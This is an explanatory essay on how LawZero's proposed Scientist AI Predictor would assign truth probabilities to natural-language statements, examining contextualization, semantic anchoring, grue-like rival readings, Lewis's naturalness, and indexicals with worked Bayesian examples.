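# How natural-language questions get their meaning in an AI model that estimates what is true

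## A model that separates what people say from what is true

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that estimates the probability that a sentence is true. A user enters a sentence in ordinary language, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", and the system returns a number between 0 and 1. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, conceived the design, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build it. The usefulness of an answer depends on how closely the claim the system evaluates matches what the user means. A mismatch probably does little damage when the sentence is about rain in Montreal, but it could do a lot when the sentence is "This action will harm people".

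The design is a reaction to how large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn. They start by learning to predict the next word of human text. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes two problems with this. People write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a model that learns to continue their text also picks up their ways of pursuing goals. People also write false things. If the internet filled up with pages stating that the Earth is flat, a model trained on those pages would tend to output the same claim, and every extra page would make the problem worse.

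A language model assigns probabilities to wordings. It gives a tiny probability to "The sum of two and two is one more than three", which is certainly true, because hardly anyone writes it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that works with the probabilities of events instead. A world model generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. A theory counts for more if it predicts the data well and if its description is short. The system reasons in logical statements because multiplying the probability of each step in an argument, given the earlier steps, gives the probability that the whole argument holds. The probabilities of the words that express the argument can't be used to calculate this. The averaging is also meant to cover instructions, so when a safety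 instruction has several plausible interpretations, the system should weigh the risk under all of them rather than choose one.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contains no equations. A year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defined one component, the Predictor, in mathematical detail.

### From raw text to records

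In this design, a statement is a sentence, formula or piece of code that describes a property the world either has or lacks. Each statement $s$ names one true-or-false variable, called its statement-variable $v_s$, which equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Bengio and colleagues give the Montreal sentence as an example of a valid statement. Nobody knows its truth value yet, but it will have one. They don't count "Hello!" as a valid statement, or "Red is the best color", which has the grammar of a factual claim but in their view expresses a preference.

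Most human text is closer to the second kind of example than to the first, or makes a claim that may be false. So before training, a step called contextualization turns raw text into two kinds of records. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proved statement. A communication act reports that a named source said something, and where and when. Contextualization treats text as a communication act unless it clearly qualifies as a measurement or a proof. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of "The Sun revolves around the Earth", which is false, but Ptolemy did write as much, so the dataset records that he wrote it. Bengio has also called this step a "truthification pipeline", in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (ELK, eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model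 to report what it has learned internally).

Factual syntax is the notation for both factual observations and hypotheses whose truth nobody has observed. Users ask about the world in factual syntax, for example whether it rains, and use communication-act syntax to ask whether somebody said that it rains.

The line between the two kinds of record can be unclear. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account, lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements. Under the conservative rule, this should enter the data as a claim by epidemiologists, along with the measurements that support it, because it is neither a single measurement nor a theorem. Bengio and colleagues let the pipeline's designers give some scientific statements factual status, so the designers will have to decide which ones qualify.

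Bengio and colleagues are similarly loose about how to repair an invalid string. In one place they repair "Red is the best color" by recording that Bengio said those words, and in another by stating that he prefers red to other colors. Quoting him is safe whatever he meant, but restating the remark as a preference is an interpretation that could be wrong, since people also say such things as a joke or to sell red paint.

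### From records to probabilities

Write $D_n$ for a dataset of $n$ records. The design starts from a prior $P_0$, a probability distribution over ways the world could be, which gives more weight to causal models with short descriptions. Updating on the records by Bayes' rule yields the posterior:

$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$$

Nobody can compute this exactly for so many variables, so the Predictor, a neural network, approximates it. Given a statement $y$ and some context $x$ (other statements to take as true), it returns $Q(y \mid x)$, an estimate of $P_n(y \mid x)$. In LawZero's example, the input is the Montreal rain sentence and the output is 0.05. The design requires a training objective that reaches its minimum only at the posterior, so that training never rewards an answer for pleasing anyone or for its effects on the world.

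The posterior $P_n$ can be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad, and a perfectly trained Predictor would reproduce the error. More computing power brings $Q$ closer to $P_n$, but making $P_n$ itself more accurate takes more or better data.

The remaining part is the Explainer, a second trained model that proposes hidden statements that might help explain a record or answer a query. The Predictor supplies the probabilities that these statements are true. For a hard question, the Explainer can suggest several small sets of relevant statements, and the system averages the Predictor's answers over them. For a mathematical conjecture, the hidden statement might be a proof sketch. If the sketch looks sound, the Predictor gives the conjecture a higher probability than it would on a quick guess. The Explainer matters more during training, because the Predictor relies on it to learn about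 things that no record states as fact.

### One record from start to finish

Bengio and colleagues use a line from the FAQ on the Flat Earth Society's website as an example. The record, $r$, begins with "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" and then quotes the claim, $c$, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²", which is the society's alternative to gravity as an explanation for why objects fall. The record is true because the website contains the line, so the variable for $r$ has the value 1. The dataset gives no value for the variable for $c$.

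In training, the Predictor has to account for $r$. The authors require that whenever a communication act asserts a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the hidden statements. It may add others, perhaps that the society's members sincerely believe the Earth is flat. Keeping only $c$, for simplicity, the probability of the record splits in two:

$$Q(r) = Q(r \mid c)\,Q(c) + Q(r \mid \neg c)\,Q(\neg c)$$

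An error in $Q(r)$ therefore leads to adjustments in $Q(c)$ as well. The variable for $c$ is a latent variable, which means that nobody observes it and the model estimates it from its effects. Since it is written in factual syntax, it is a factual latent.

Bayes' rule shows how far the record should move that estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of the claim given physics and astronomy are one in a million, and that the society would publish the line with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. Seeing the record multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so they remain roughly one in a million. A source that would make the claim either way provides almost no evidence for it. A thousand more pages from the same society would mostly be evidence about the society. Bengio and colleagues expect the claim to end up with negligible probability because it conflicts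 with most of the data. Each record includes its source, venue and date so that the Predictor can learn which sources to discount.

After this process, a user could ask whether the society made the claim and get an answer near 1, then ask whether the claim is true and get an answer near 0.

### What exists so far

All of this is a specification. Bengio and colleagues state only what contextualization must do and give no finished algorithm for it. They report no trained Predictor or experiments, and they say their premises about language should be tested in any concrete implementation. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), likewise describes it as a mathematical framework.

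As of late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no results from a trained Predictor. It listed the conceptual papers and one experimental study, on whether existing language models can detect noise in their own activations. Work seems to be in progress. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. MATS's *LawZero*, a call for junior researchers to join a mentoring program in the winter of 2027, includes a project to test whether contextualization helps against biases from unreliable text. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 10, 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They would first be used as a guardrail, a check that blocks another AI system's action when the predicted risk of harm is too high.

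### One string, one variable

The design has a gap at the step from a quoted claim to the claim itself, and three terms from the philosophy of language help to locate it. A sentence is a string of words that follows the grammar of some language. A proposition is what someone claims by using a sentence on some occasion. The proposition, not the sentence, is what is true or false. "It is raining" and "Il pleut" are two sentences that can express one proposition, while "I am hungry" expresses a different proposition for each person who says it. A truth condition is what the world must be like for a proposition to be true. For the Montreal sentence, it is roughly that rain falls somewhere in the city on that date.

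Truth values belong to propositions, but the design assigns them to strings. Each statement gets exactly one variable, with one value in every possible world. Two strings that express the same proposition do little harm. The Predictor has to learn that their variables have the same value, but the data contain plenty of paraphrases to learn this from. A string causes more trouble when it expresses several propositions or no definite one.

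The flat-Earth line, "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²", can be true or false depending on what the speaker means. An accelerometer lying on the ground reads about 9.8 m/s² upward, and in general relativity this means that the ground really does accelerate upward relative to anything in free fall. A physics teacher could therefore say the line, a little loosely, and be right. The flat-Earth society means that a flat disc is speeding up through space, which is wrong. As communication acts, the two remarks are separate records with separate sources, and both are true as records of what was said. But the required latent omits the source. In Bengio and colleagues' account, the same sequence of tokens names both the factual latent and the content of the communicated claim, so both records point to a single variable, and no single value of it is correct for both speakers'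 meanings.

Less exotic cases are common. One of LawZero's own examples of a legitimate claim, that global average temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035, doesn't include a baseline. Such a rise is quite likely if measured from the late nineteenth century, but close to impossible if measured from today.

The assumption holds by definition, since only strings that describe a determinate property of the world count as statements. The difficulty is then deciding which strings qualify. For training data, contextualization is meant to decide this, but it has no algorithm yet. For a user's question, nothing even requires the decision to be made, because the formal definition of a query already presupposes valid statements. The paper acknowledges part of this problem when it responds to the objection that moral and other contested claims may have no truth value by limiting its accuracy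 guarantees to determinate claims. It does not estimate how many of the sentences people would actually type are determinate.

Bengio and colleagues also want doubt about a question's meaning to show up as uncertainty in the answer, much as the 2025 proposal would have averaged over interpretations. This aim is sensible, but it requires a right reading for the Predictor to be uncertain about, and the string alone may not determine one. They grant that skill with language does not guarantee that a variable written in factual syntax has the intended meaning. Their accuracy argument explicitly assumes an adequate grasp of natural language. They support this assumption mainly with what they call semantic anchoring, the idea that a factual latent gets its meaning from all the records it helps to explain.

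## How human usage is meant to fix the meaning of a statement

In an ordinary probabilistic model, a variable gets its meaning from labelled examples. If doctors record which patients have a fever, the model's fever variable is about fever because the doctors filled in its values. Scientist AI can't rely on this, since nobody fills in the values of most of its variables. Bengio explained in his talk that these variables instead get their meaning from text that describes them. But to an untrained network that text is only a string, so training has to connect the words "it rains in Montreal" with rain in Montreal, and semantic anchoring is the argument that it will.

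### The anchoring argument

The rule in the flat-Earth example requires the truth of every asserted claim to be among the hidden statements. This gives each claim a variable but doesn't determine what the Predictor uses the variable for. The equation that splits the probability of the society's record between $c$ and $\neg c$ gives the same sum if the two are swapped throughout. A Predictor that used 1 to mean "false" for this claim alone would therefore predict the society's website exactly as well as one that used it to mean "true".

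Bengio and colleagues rely on the rest of the dataset to rule out such a swap. The words that name the hidden claim are the same words the society used to assert it. The claim also appears in paraphrases, translations and denials by many authors from different periods, and it has logical consequences that measurements can contradict. One hidden variable has to fit all of this. If the Predictor reversed the meaning of a single sentence, it would need an exception for that sentence wherever related sentences occur. Reversing every hidden statement together would avoid the exceptions, but it would conflict with the measurements and proofs, which enter the dataset with the value 1. These factual observations therefore matter a great deal, even though they are a small part of the data.

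Exceptions lower a reading's prior probability because the prior favors short descriptions. In the formal model, a hypothesis about the world is a program that gives each statement-variable an equation, which computes its value from other variables and chance. A reading of a sentence corresponds roughly to the equation for its variable. The sentence is equally long under every reading, but an odd reading needs a longer equation. Bengio and colleagues don't spell out this correspondence between readings and equations. It would also explain how the posterior can represent uncertainty about what a sentence means, by spreading probability over programs that give the sentence different equations.

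One natural alternative is a model that does without facts and treats "people say that $x$" as its basic variable. Bengio and colleagues expect a model with facts to do better, because states of the world generally cause beliefs, which cause assertions. A single fact, such as "compound C has property P", can explain what people say in many unrelated settings, whereas a model built from assertions alone has to account for each setting separately.

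### Counting the cost in bits

Some invented numbers show how large the penalty can be. An event that a model predicts with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to record, so better predictions make the record shorter. Suppose a Montreal diarist wrote "It rained today" on 20 days, and the dataset also shows that a rain gauge collected water on each of those days. On the intended interpretation, "it rained" means that water fell from the sky, and on such days the gauge collects water with probability 0.9. On a rival interpretation, it means that the diarist felt gloomy, and on gloomy days the gauge collects water with probability 0.5. Both interpretations explain the diary equally well.

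The intended reading pays about 0.15 bits for each gauge reading, or 3 bits in total. The rival pays 1 bit each, or 20 in total. Let $K_I$ and $K_R$ be the lengths of the two descriptions in bits, and let the prior give a description of length $K$ a weight of $2^{-K}$. Then Bayes' rule gives

$$\log_2\frac{P(I \mid D)}{P(R \mid D)} = (K_R - K_I) + \sum_{i=1}^{20}\log_2\frac{P(r_i \mid I)}{P(r_i \mid R)} \approx (K_R - K_I) + 17$$

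The records favor the intended reading by 17 bits, a factor of about 127,000 in the odds. The rival reading can match it only if its description is 17 bits shorter, roughly the length of two typed characters. After 200 days the records would favor the intended reading by 170 bits, while the descriptions would be no longer than before.

The sum treats the records as independent once the reading is settled, but real records often aren't, because people copy a lot of text. If twenty websites copy one weather service, together they provide little more evidence than a single record.

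The same arithmetic can also count against the intended reading, because human words have irregular meanings. Suppose a word has an exception that takes 15 bits to describe, and including it raises the probability of each relevant record from 0.5 to 0.9. Each such record saves 0.85 bits, so 18 of them are needed to offset the exception's length. With only five, the odds would be about 1,700 to 1 in favor of a simpler meaning that nobody has in mind. The model could therefore miss exceptions that people follow consistently but rarely write about.

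### Where the records run out

A misreading that never conflicts with a record incurs no 17-bit penalty. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the standard example in the 1950s. Something is "grue" if people examine it before some future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two statements imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

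The Montreal sentence has a rival reading of this kind. Suppose "it rains" means that rain falls, for dates up to the end of 2029, and that snow falls, for dates after that. This reading predicts every existing record as well as the ordinary one does, and only its extra clause lowers its prior weight. If the clause adds 20 bits, the rival starts with a weight of about one in a million. No record from before 2030 will change that weight, so the rival has no noticeable effect on the answer for January 1st, 2030. If the clause adds only 3 bits, the rival has a weight of one in nine. If the chance of rain is 5% and the chance of snow is 40%, the answer then rises from 0.05 to about 0.09. The size of the error therefore depends on how many bits the prior assigns to the clause.

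There are also about 1,100 such rivals, one for each day remaining before 2030. Each needs about ten extra bits to specify the date of its switch, which lowers its weight, but together they weigh about as much as a single rival whose date took no bits to specify.

Bengio and colleagues require every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, since the laws of nature don't change over time. They don't specify which past variable, so the rival reading, in which the sentence about rain in 2030 shares its mechanism with past snowfall, also satisfies the requirement.

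Gaps in meaning are more serious for statements about things nobody can ever observe directly than for statements about things like rain. Bengio and colleagues list people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable. They require the data to become increasingly informative, but only up to what all observable variables together could reveal. If two readings of "she meant to deceive him" agree about everything observable, more data will never distinguish between them.

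A rival reading of such sentences can also be short. For example, the Predictor might read "$x$" as "a well-informed person would say that $x$". This reading loses bits wherever instruments contradict informed opinion. Where the only evidence is what people say, it may lose none, and it isn't obviously longer than the intended reading. The rule that separates a claim's truth from its assertion doesn't exclude it either, because what a well-informed person would say is a different variable from what the actual speaker said.

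### Keeping the right reading in play

Since the data may not determine a single reading, Bengio and colleagues require only semantic coverage, which is weaker than correct interpretation. A Predictor has semantic coverage for a family of queries if it doesn't confidently exclude the intended reading, except where the data rule that reading out by deduction. Any remaining doubt about meaning should appear as uncertainty in the answer.

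Suppose the Predictor gives a weight of 0.7 to a wrong reading, on which the answer is 0.01, and 0.3 to the intended reading, on which the answer is 0.6. It returns $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.6 \approx 0.19$. This is far from the correct 0.6, so the user is still badly misinformed, but less so than if the Predictor had settled on the wrong reading and returned 0.01. The definition gives no threshold for "confidently", so it is unclear how much weight the intended reading must keep. Bengio and colleagues do set explicit thresholds in their separate definition of epistemic caution, which covers confidence that the posterior doesn't support.

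Semantic coverage can also conflict with the training target. In the example of the 15-bit exception, the posterior odds are 1,700 to 1 in favor of the wrong meaning, although no deduction rules out the right one. A Predictor that matched this posterior exactly would lack semantic coverage by any ordinary standard of confidence. Bengio and colleagues define an accurate Predictor as one that approaches the posterior and also has coverage, so their definition can be met only with a prior that lets a Predictor do both.

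The paper's accuracy argument relies on an assumption about language, Assumption 4.11, which states that with enough contextualized data and computation, the trained Predictor has semantic coverage on the kinds of statement that matter. The paper calls its claims about factual latents and language "empirical adequacy premises" rather than results.

Part of the support comes from existing language models, which plainly handle language well. But Bengio and colleagues want to train the Predictor from scratch on contextualized data, so they must also argue that it would become comparably skilled. They reason that contextualization adds information to the text and removes none, and that one could in principle recover next-word predictions from the Predictor's probabilities. They haven't verified this in practice.

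When an audience member asked which part of the program might be hardest, Bengio said the meaning of the latent variables might drift. He said he had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare the Predictor's interpretations with an ordinary language model's. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that scattered errors of meaning are unlikely to combine into a catastrophe.

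### Use, community and surroundings

One family of philosophical views, which goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, holds that words get their meaning from how people use them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the related problem of what the internal states of a mind or an AI system represent, and finds two main kinds of answer. On the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about. For example, certain neurons represent edges because they fire when edges are present. On the second, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it, including the inferences the system draws from it. According to Chalmers, the first approach works well for perception but less well for concepts such as democracy, while the second works better for abstract concepts but often leaves their content indeterminate.

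Semantic anchoring draws on both measurements, such as rain gauge readings, and the entailments and contradictions that constrain how the Predictor can use a statement. "It rains" has plenty of each. Few instruments can measure whether "This country is a democracy" is true, so its meaning depends mostly on use. If Chalmers is right, statements like this are likely to keep several possible readings.

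Two thought experiments that Hilary Putnam published in 1975 suggest that a speaker's own understanding isn't enough to fix what a word refers to. He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that "water" still referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because speakers use the word for whatever is the same liquid as the samples around them. He also admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell the trees apart.

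Tyler Burge extended the point in 1979. In his example, a patient tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, and the doctor replies that arthritis affects only joints. Burge held that the community's usage settles what the patient's word means, so the patient had a false belief about arthritis rather than a true belief about some other condition that he privately called "arthritis".

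The Predictor would handle Burge's patient in much the same way. A given string has the same variable whoever says it, so his remark raises the hypothesis that he has arthritis in his thigh, which the medical literature makes very improbable. The Explainer could add the explanation that his thigh hurts. Records made by people who can identify elms would likewise shape what "elm" means for everyone else.

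Putnam's view and semantic anchoring have different implications for the word "water" in 1750. For Putnam, its reference was already settled, although no record at the time could have shown how. A Predictor trained on the records of 1750 could not have told whether the word meant "H₂O" or "clear, drinkable liquid", so it should have been uncertain when asked about XYZ. It could have done better only by learning from those records that people use "water" for one underlying kind of stuff, whatever that turns out to be.

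### Simplicity in place of naturalness

The philosopher David Lewis worked on a problem very close to the swap of $c$ and $\neg c$. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams, 2011) explains it by reshuffling all objects. We start with a sensible interpretation of a language, then reinterpret every name to refer to a different object and adjust every predicate to compensate, so that "is white" applies to an object exactly when its counterpart in the reshuffling is white. Every sentence keeps its truth conditions, but "that puffin" might now refer to something near Alpha Centauri. As long as usage concerns only whole sentences, it fits both interpretations equally well.

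Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, even though any collection of objects, however arbitrary, corresponds to some property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* quotes his complaint: "Properties carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well." As Williams reconstructs the theory, the most natural properties come from fundamental physics, and the longer another property's shortest definition in terms of these, the less natural it is. On this theory, the right interpretation is the one that best balances fitting usage with assigning natural meanings.

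The equation in bits has the same two parts. The sum over records measures fit, and the difference in description length stands in for naturalness. The compression argument resembles this account more than the other philosophical accounts. Bayes' rule also sets the tradeoff between the two parts, so a reading whose description is one bit longer must predict the records one bit better to compensate.

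Lewis scholars disagree about whether he held this theory. Schwarz thinks he didn't, and argues in *Against Magnetism* (2013) that there is no evidence Lewis ever endorsed it. He describes the theory as a balance between making the sentences that speakers accept true and giving their words natural referents. Brian Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* treats "meaning = use plus naturalness" as a fallible rule of thumb. The comparison with Scientist AI doesn't depend on who is right. The theory Schwarz describes favors interpretations that make accepted sentences true, whereas the Predictor has to explain why people accept them, and sometimes the best explanation is that those people are wrong.

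A simplicity prior can replace naturalness only if it measures length in a suitable language, as Goodman's example shows. Suppose "bleen" means the same as "grue" but with blue and green exchanged. An English speaker has to mention a date to define "grue", but someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" has to mention one to define "green". Williams gives a more extreme case from Lewis, in which adding a predicate F that means "is such that physical theory T holds" allows all of T to be stated as "something is F". Lewis avoided this problem by measuring length only in a language whose predicates stand for perfectly natural properties.

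The problem also arises in real science. Williams reports an argument that physicists' use of "mass" before the twentieth century fitted rest mass and relativistic mass (which increases with speed) equally well. Each can easily be defined from the other by multiplying or dividing by a factor that depends on speed, so which one has the shorter description depends on which one the language takes as basic.

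By a standard theorem, the choice between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between them. When records keep arriving, as in the diary example, the evidence eventually outweighs this difference. But if no record bears on a grue-like rival, the difference could determine whether that rival is preferred.

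Bengio and colleagues would write their descriptions in natural language, mathematics and code. Williams considers a similar option, measuring description length in English, but finds it arbitrary as a general account of reference. He objects that if the French used "vert" for a slightly bluer range than "green", a preference for properties with English names would misinterpret them. He also thinks it would work badly for aliens. For a system that answers human questions, a bias toward human vocabulary is mostly welcome, and records of French usage could correct the error about "vert".

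His complaint about circularity is harder to answer. Measuring length in English assumes the meanings of English words, which the Predictor still has to learn. A program that refers to the variable "is green" is equally short whether that variable tracks green things or grue ones. Short names help only if the model's basic variables already match human concepts, and they may not.

The dataset itself may help with some words. Schwarz's blog post *Reference Magnetism* suggests that when people use a word such as "tiger", they already intend an objectively natural class of animals, so facts about usage include the preference for naturalness. The Predictor could learn this habit from examples in the dataset, such as people no longer counting whales as fish once they learned more biology. It could also learn that thousands of ordinary words have passed through thousands of dates without a grue-like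 switch, and assign such switches a lower probability in general. Goodman would reply that what counts as a switch again depends on which words are basic, so this evidence leaves less for the prior to settle but doesn't remove the need for it.

People don't use "harm" and "consent" the way they use "tiger", to refer to whichever scientific kind fits most closely. A preference for the nearest simple property could distort the meaning of these words, for example by limiting "harm" to physical injury. Records of use have to support the exceptions to any simple definition, including exceptions that people seldom write down.

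## Speaker, time and place: sentences that need context

Even a Predictor that had learned the meaning of every English word couldn't tell whether "The president is ill" is true without context. The sentence could be about the president of France or of a chess club, and its present tense refers to the time when someone uses it. Philosophers use the term "indexicals" for words such as "I", "here", "now" and "yesterday", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* lists verb tenses and adjectives such as "local" as further candidates. If tenses count, most everyday sentences contain an indexical.

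### Character and content

The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished two things that people call meaning. An expression's character is the rule that competent speakers know, and its content is what someone says by using it on a particular occasion. The character of "I" is roughly "whoever is speaking". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* (2001), "I" has one character but different contents in different contexts, so "I am hungry" expresses a different proposition for each speaker.

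The character $\chi$ of a sentence determines its content $\chi(c)$ in the context $c$ where someone uses it. The truth value of that content is $\chi(c)(w)$, which is 1 or 0, where $w$ is a way the world could be. Scientist AI gives each string a variable whose value depends only on $w$, not on $c$, so the string must already include any context needed to interpret it.

"I am here now" shows why both steps matter. Almost anyone who says it speaks truly, because speakers are where they are when they speak. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Indexicals* mentions a familiar exception, the recorded message "I am not here now".) But if Ann says it in Montreal at noon, her claim could have been false, since she might have stayed in Toronto. A Predictor that gave the sentence a probability near 1 without its context would be following the sentence's character correctly, but its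 answer would contain no information about where anyone is.

David Lewis drew a related distinction between context and index. In *Index, context, and content* (2012, first published in 1980), he argues that the meaning of a sentence must determine the contexts in which it is true and contribute to the meanings of longer sentences. The first task requires a context, which is the whole occasion on which someone speaks. The second requires an index, which is a list of features such as time and place that other words can shift one at a time. In "It will rain here", for example, "will" moves the time forward without changing the place. Lewis had once hoped to include all the relevant features of context in such a list, but in *Postscripts to "General Semantics"* (1983) he admitted that his lists had been "far too small".

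### Sentences that carry their own context

W. V. Quine called a sentence "eternal" if its truth value stays the same no matter who utters it or when. In *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, Kaplan gives an example of how to make one. When he says "I was insulted yesterday", he expresses roughly what anyone could express at any time with "David Kaplan is insulted on April 20, 1973".

Contextualization tries to supply this context for the whole dataset by attaching a source, venue and timestamp to each communication act. Suppose Ann Roy writes "I am lost" on a hiking forum. The record that she wrote those words there on May 3rd, 2024, is close to an eternal sentence. But the design also needs a hidden statement for the truth of her claim, and if that statement is just "I am lost", the same variable covers everyone else's claim to be lost. The flat-Earth line had the same problem, but here it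 arises even though everyone uses the words in the same way.

The obvious fix is to rewrite the inner claim too, as "Ann Roy is lost on May 3rd, 2024". Bengio and colleagues do something similar when they turn a remark about red into a statement about Yoshua's preferences. But they don't require this for claims inside communication acts, and rewriting those claims doesn't fit their account of anchoring, in which the same tokens name both the claim and the hidden statement. They could drop that detail without losing much. The Predictor would then have to learn what "is lost" means from many different sentences about different hikers, as people do.

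The metadata won't always be enough to rewrite a sentence. According to Schlenker (2010), in *Indexicals*, "I", "here" and "now" require only facts about who is talking to whom, where and when, whereas "that" and many uses of "he" also require the speaker's intentions. A timestamp doesn't record those intentions. Even "here" can be a problem, because a venue such as a web forum doesn't reveal where Ann was sitting, and someone who points at a map and says "Next week, I'll be here" means the place on the map, not their current location.

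### Taking the Montreal sentence apart

"It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" needs more detail to be eternal, even though it names a city and a date. The date depends on the time zone. A shower at 11 p.m. on New Year's Eve in Montreal falls on January 1st in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is five hours ahead. "Montreal" could mean the city, the island or the metropolitan area. The city absorbed the other municipalities on the island in 2002, and fifteen of them left again in 2006, including Westmount, which Montreal surrounds. It's unclear whether rain that falls only on Westmount counts as rain in Montreal. It's also unclear whether a few drops count, or freezing rain, which falls as liquid and turns to ice when it lands.

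A careful user might therefore ask about a more specific sentence: "At least 0.2 mm of liquid precipitation, including freezing rain, falls in the City of Montreal between 05:00 UTC on January 1st, 2030, and 05:00 UTC on January 2nd." This is still ambiguous. "The City of Montreal" needs a date, because the city's boundaries can change. "At least 0.2 mm" could apply to the wettest street or to the average over the city. "Liquid" could describe the precipitation as it falls or when it lands, which matters for rain that freezes on the way down.

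Naming a weather station would remove most of this ambiguity. The main airport is the natural choice, but it lies mostly in Dorval, another of the municipalities that left Montreal in 2006. The station could also close or move before 2030. Naming a station also changes the question slightly, because it is then about what a gauge collects rather than about rain.

The repairs have no natural end, but in practice a user can stop early. For any two versions $A$ and $B$ of a question,

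$$|P(A) - P(B)| \le P(A \text{ and } B \text{ differ in truth value})$$

If there is a 2% chance that freezing rain is the only rain that day, counting it as rain can't change the answer by more than 0.02. Most users can ignore a difference that small, but people who bet on the weather can't, so they write the rules down in advance. This limit doesn't help with "The president is a woman". In 2026 that was true of Mexico's president and false of France's, so the two readings certainly differ and the answer could be anything from 0 to 1.

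Some sentences depend on context even though they contain no word, such as "I" or "today", that could be replaced to supply it. A teacher who reports "Everyone passed" means everyone in a certain class who took a certain exam. Taken literally, the sentence is about all of humanity and deserves a probability near 0. Adding the teacher's name and the date would narrow down the class but wouldn't settle whether the teacher was counting the student who dropped out in October.

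### When a description can't replace "I" or "now"

Some philosophers think that even a perfect eternal sentence loses something that words like "I" and "now" express. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". If we replace "I" with "John Perry", we can explain why he stopped only by adding that he believed "I am John Perry", which brings the indexical back. In another of his examples, a professor knows that a meeting starts at noon but gets up only when he realizes that it starts now.

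Perry also imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook. They could mark all the same eternal sentences in it as true and still disagree about where they are. The Predictor has the same limitation as the guidebook. It might estimate correctly that the Mt. Tallac trail leads out of the wilderness, but a camper would still need to know whether the path in front of her is the Mt. Tallac trail. She has to replace "this path" with a name before she asks, and if she picks the wrong name, she will stay lost because the answer, though accurate, will be about a different path.

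Philosophers dispute whether these cases reveal anything special about belief, though the camper can pick the wrong name whoever is right. Cappelen and Dever, in a 2013 book quoted in *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, call the entire topic "an illusion". Ruth Millikan argues in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (2021), an expanded version of a 1990 paper, that the relations we must take into account to act are generally not the ones indexicals express. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that some indexicals are essential.

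Bengio and colleagues avoid an essential "I" in questions about the model's own answers by naming each released answer. The name $\widetilde{Q}_n(y \mid x)$ refers to the answer released for question $y$ in context $x$ after training on $n$ records. To forecast a bank run, for example, the Predictor may have to allow for savers reading its forecast. It can estimate the effects of the named answer just as it would for a newspaper's forecast. Bengio and colleagues also want the released number to remain the Predictor's estimate once it takes those effects into account. The surrounding code tries out a number under this name and then releases it. The code therefore makes the connection that Perry made when he looked into his own cart, and the Predictor doesn't need to know which system it is.

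These questions therefore don't seem to be essentially indexical for the Predictor, as long as the name identifies the right answer. It might not, because the name includes the number of records but no release date. An answer released in March and again in June has the same name both times, although the two releases could have different effects.

Some questions have no counterpart in this notation. Bengio and colleagues build their statements in layers, and a statement about a released answer always belongs to a higher layer than the question that was answered, so a statement can't be about the answer to itself. But a user can type "Your answer to this question will be below 0.5". Any answer below 0.5 would make that true, and any other answer would make it false, so no number is acceptable. Some step before the Predictor has to catch such questions.

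### How well language models fill in the context

Contextualization would need software that rewrites sentences on a huge scale. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, defined the task as using a sentence's surroundings to rewrite it so that readers can interpret it alone, without changing its meaning. They collected human rewrites of Wikipedia sentences and trained models on them. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) included a manual check of a language model's work on 80 sentences, and 76 passed. In three of the four failures, the model had added outside knowledge, such as the fact that conventional fossil-fuel vehicles have internal combustion engines. Such additions are often true and easy to overlook, but in a communication act they would attribute to a source something it never said.

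Older tests of question answering partly hid the problem of missing context. *SituatedQA* (2021) drew on existing collections of questions and had three people judge whether each answer depended on time or place. Many questions depended on time, because earlier annotators had given whatever answer was current, but few depended on place, because annotators couldn't agree on the assumed place and often rejected such questions as ambiguous. FreshQA, a later test, sorts questions by how quickly their answers change. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) used 418 questions from FreshQA's April 2026 version. The answers never change for 147 of them, change slowly for 127 and change fast for 144.

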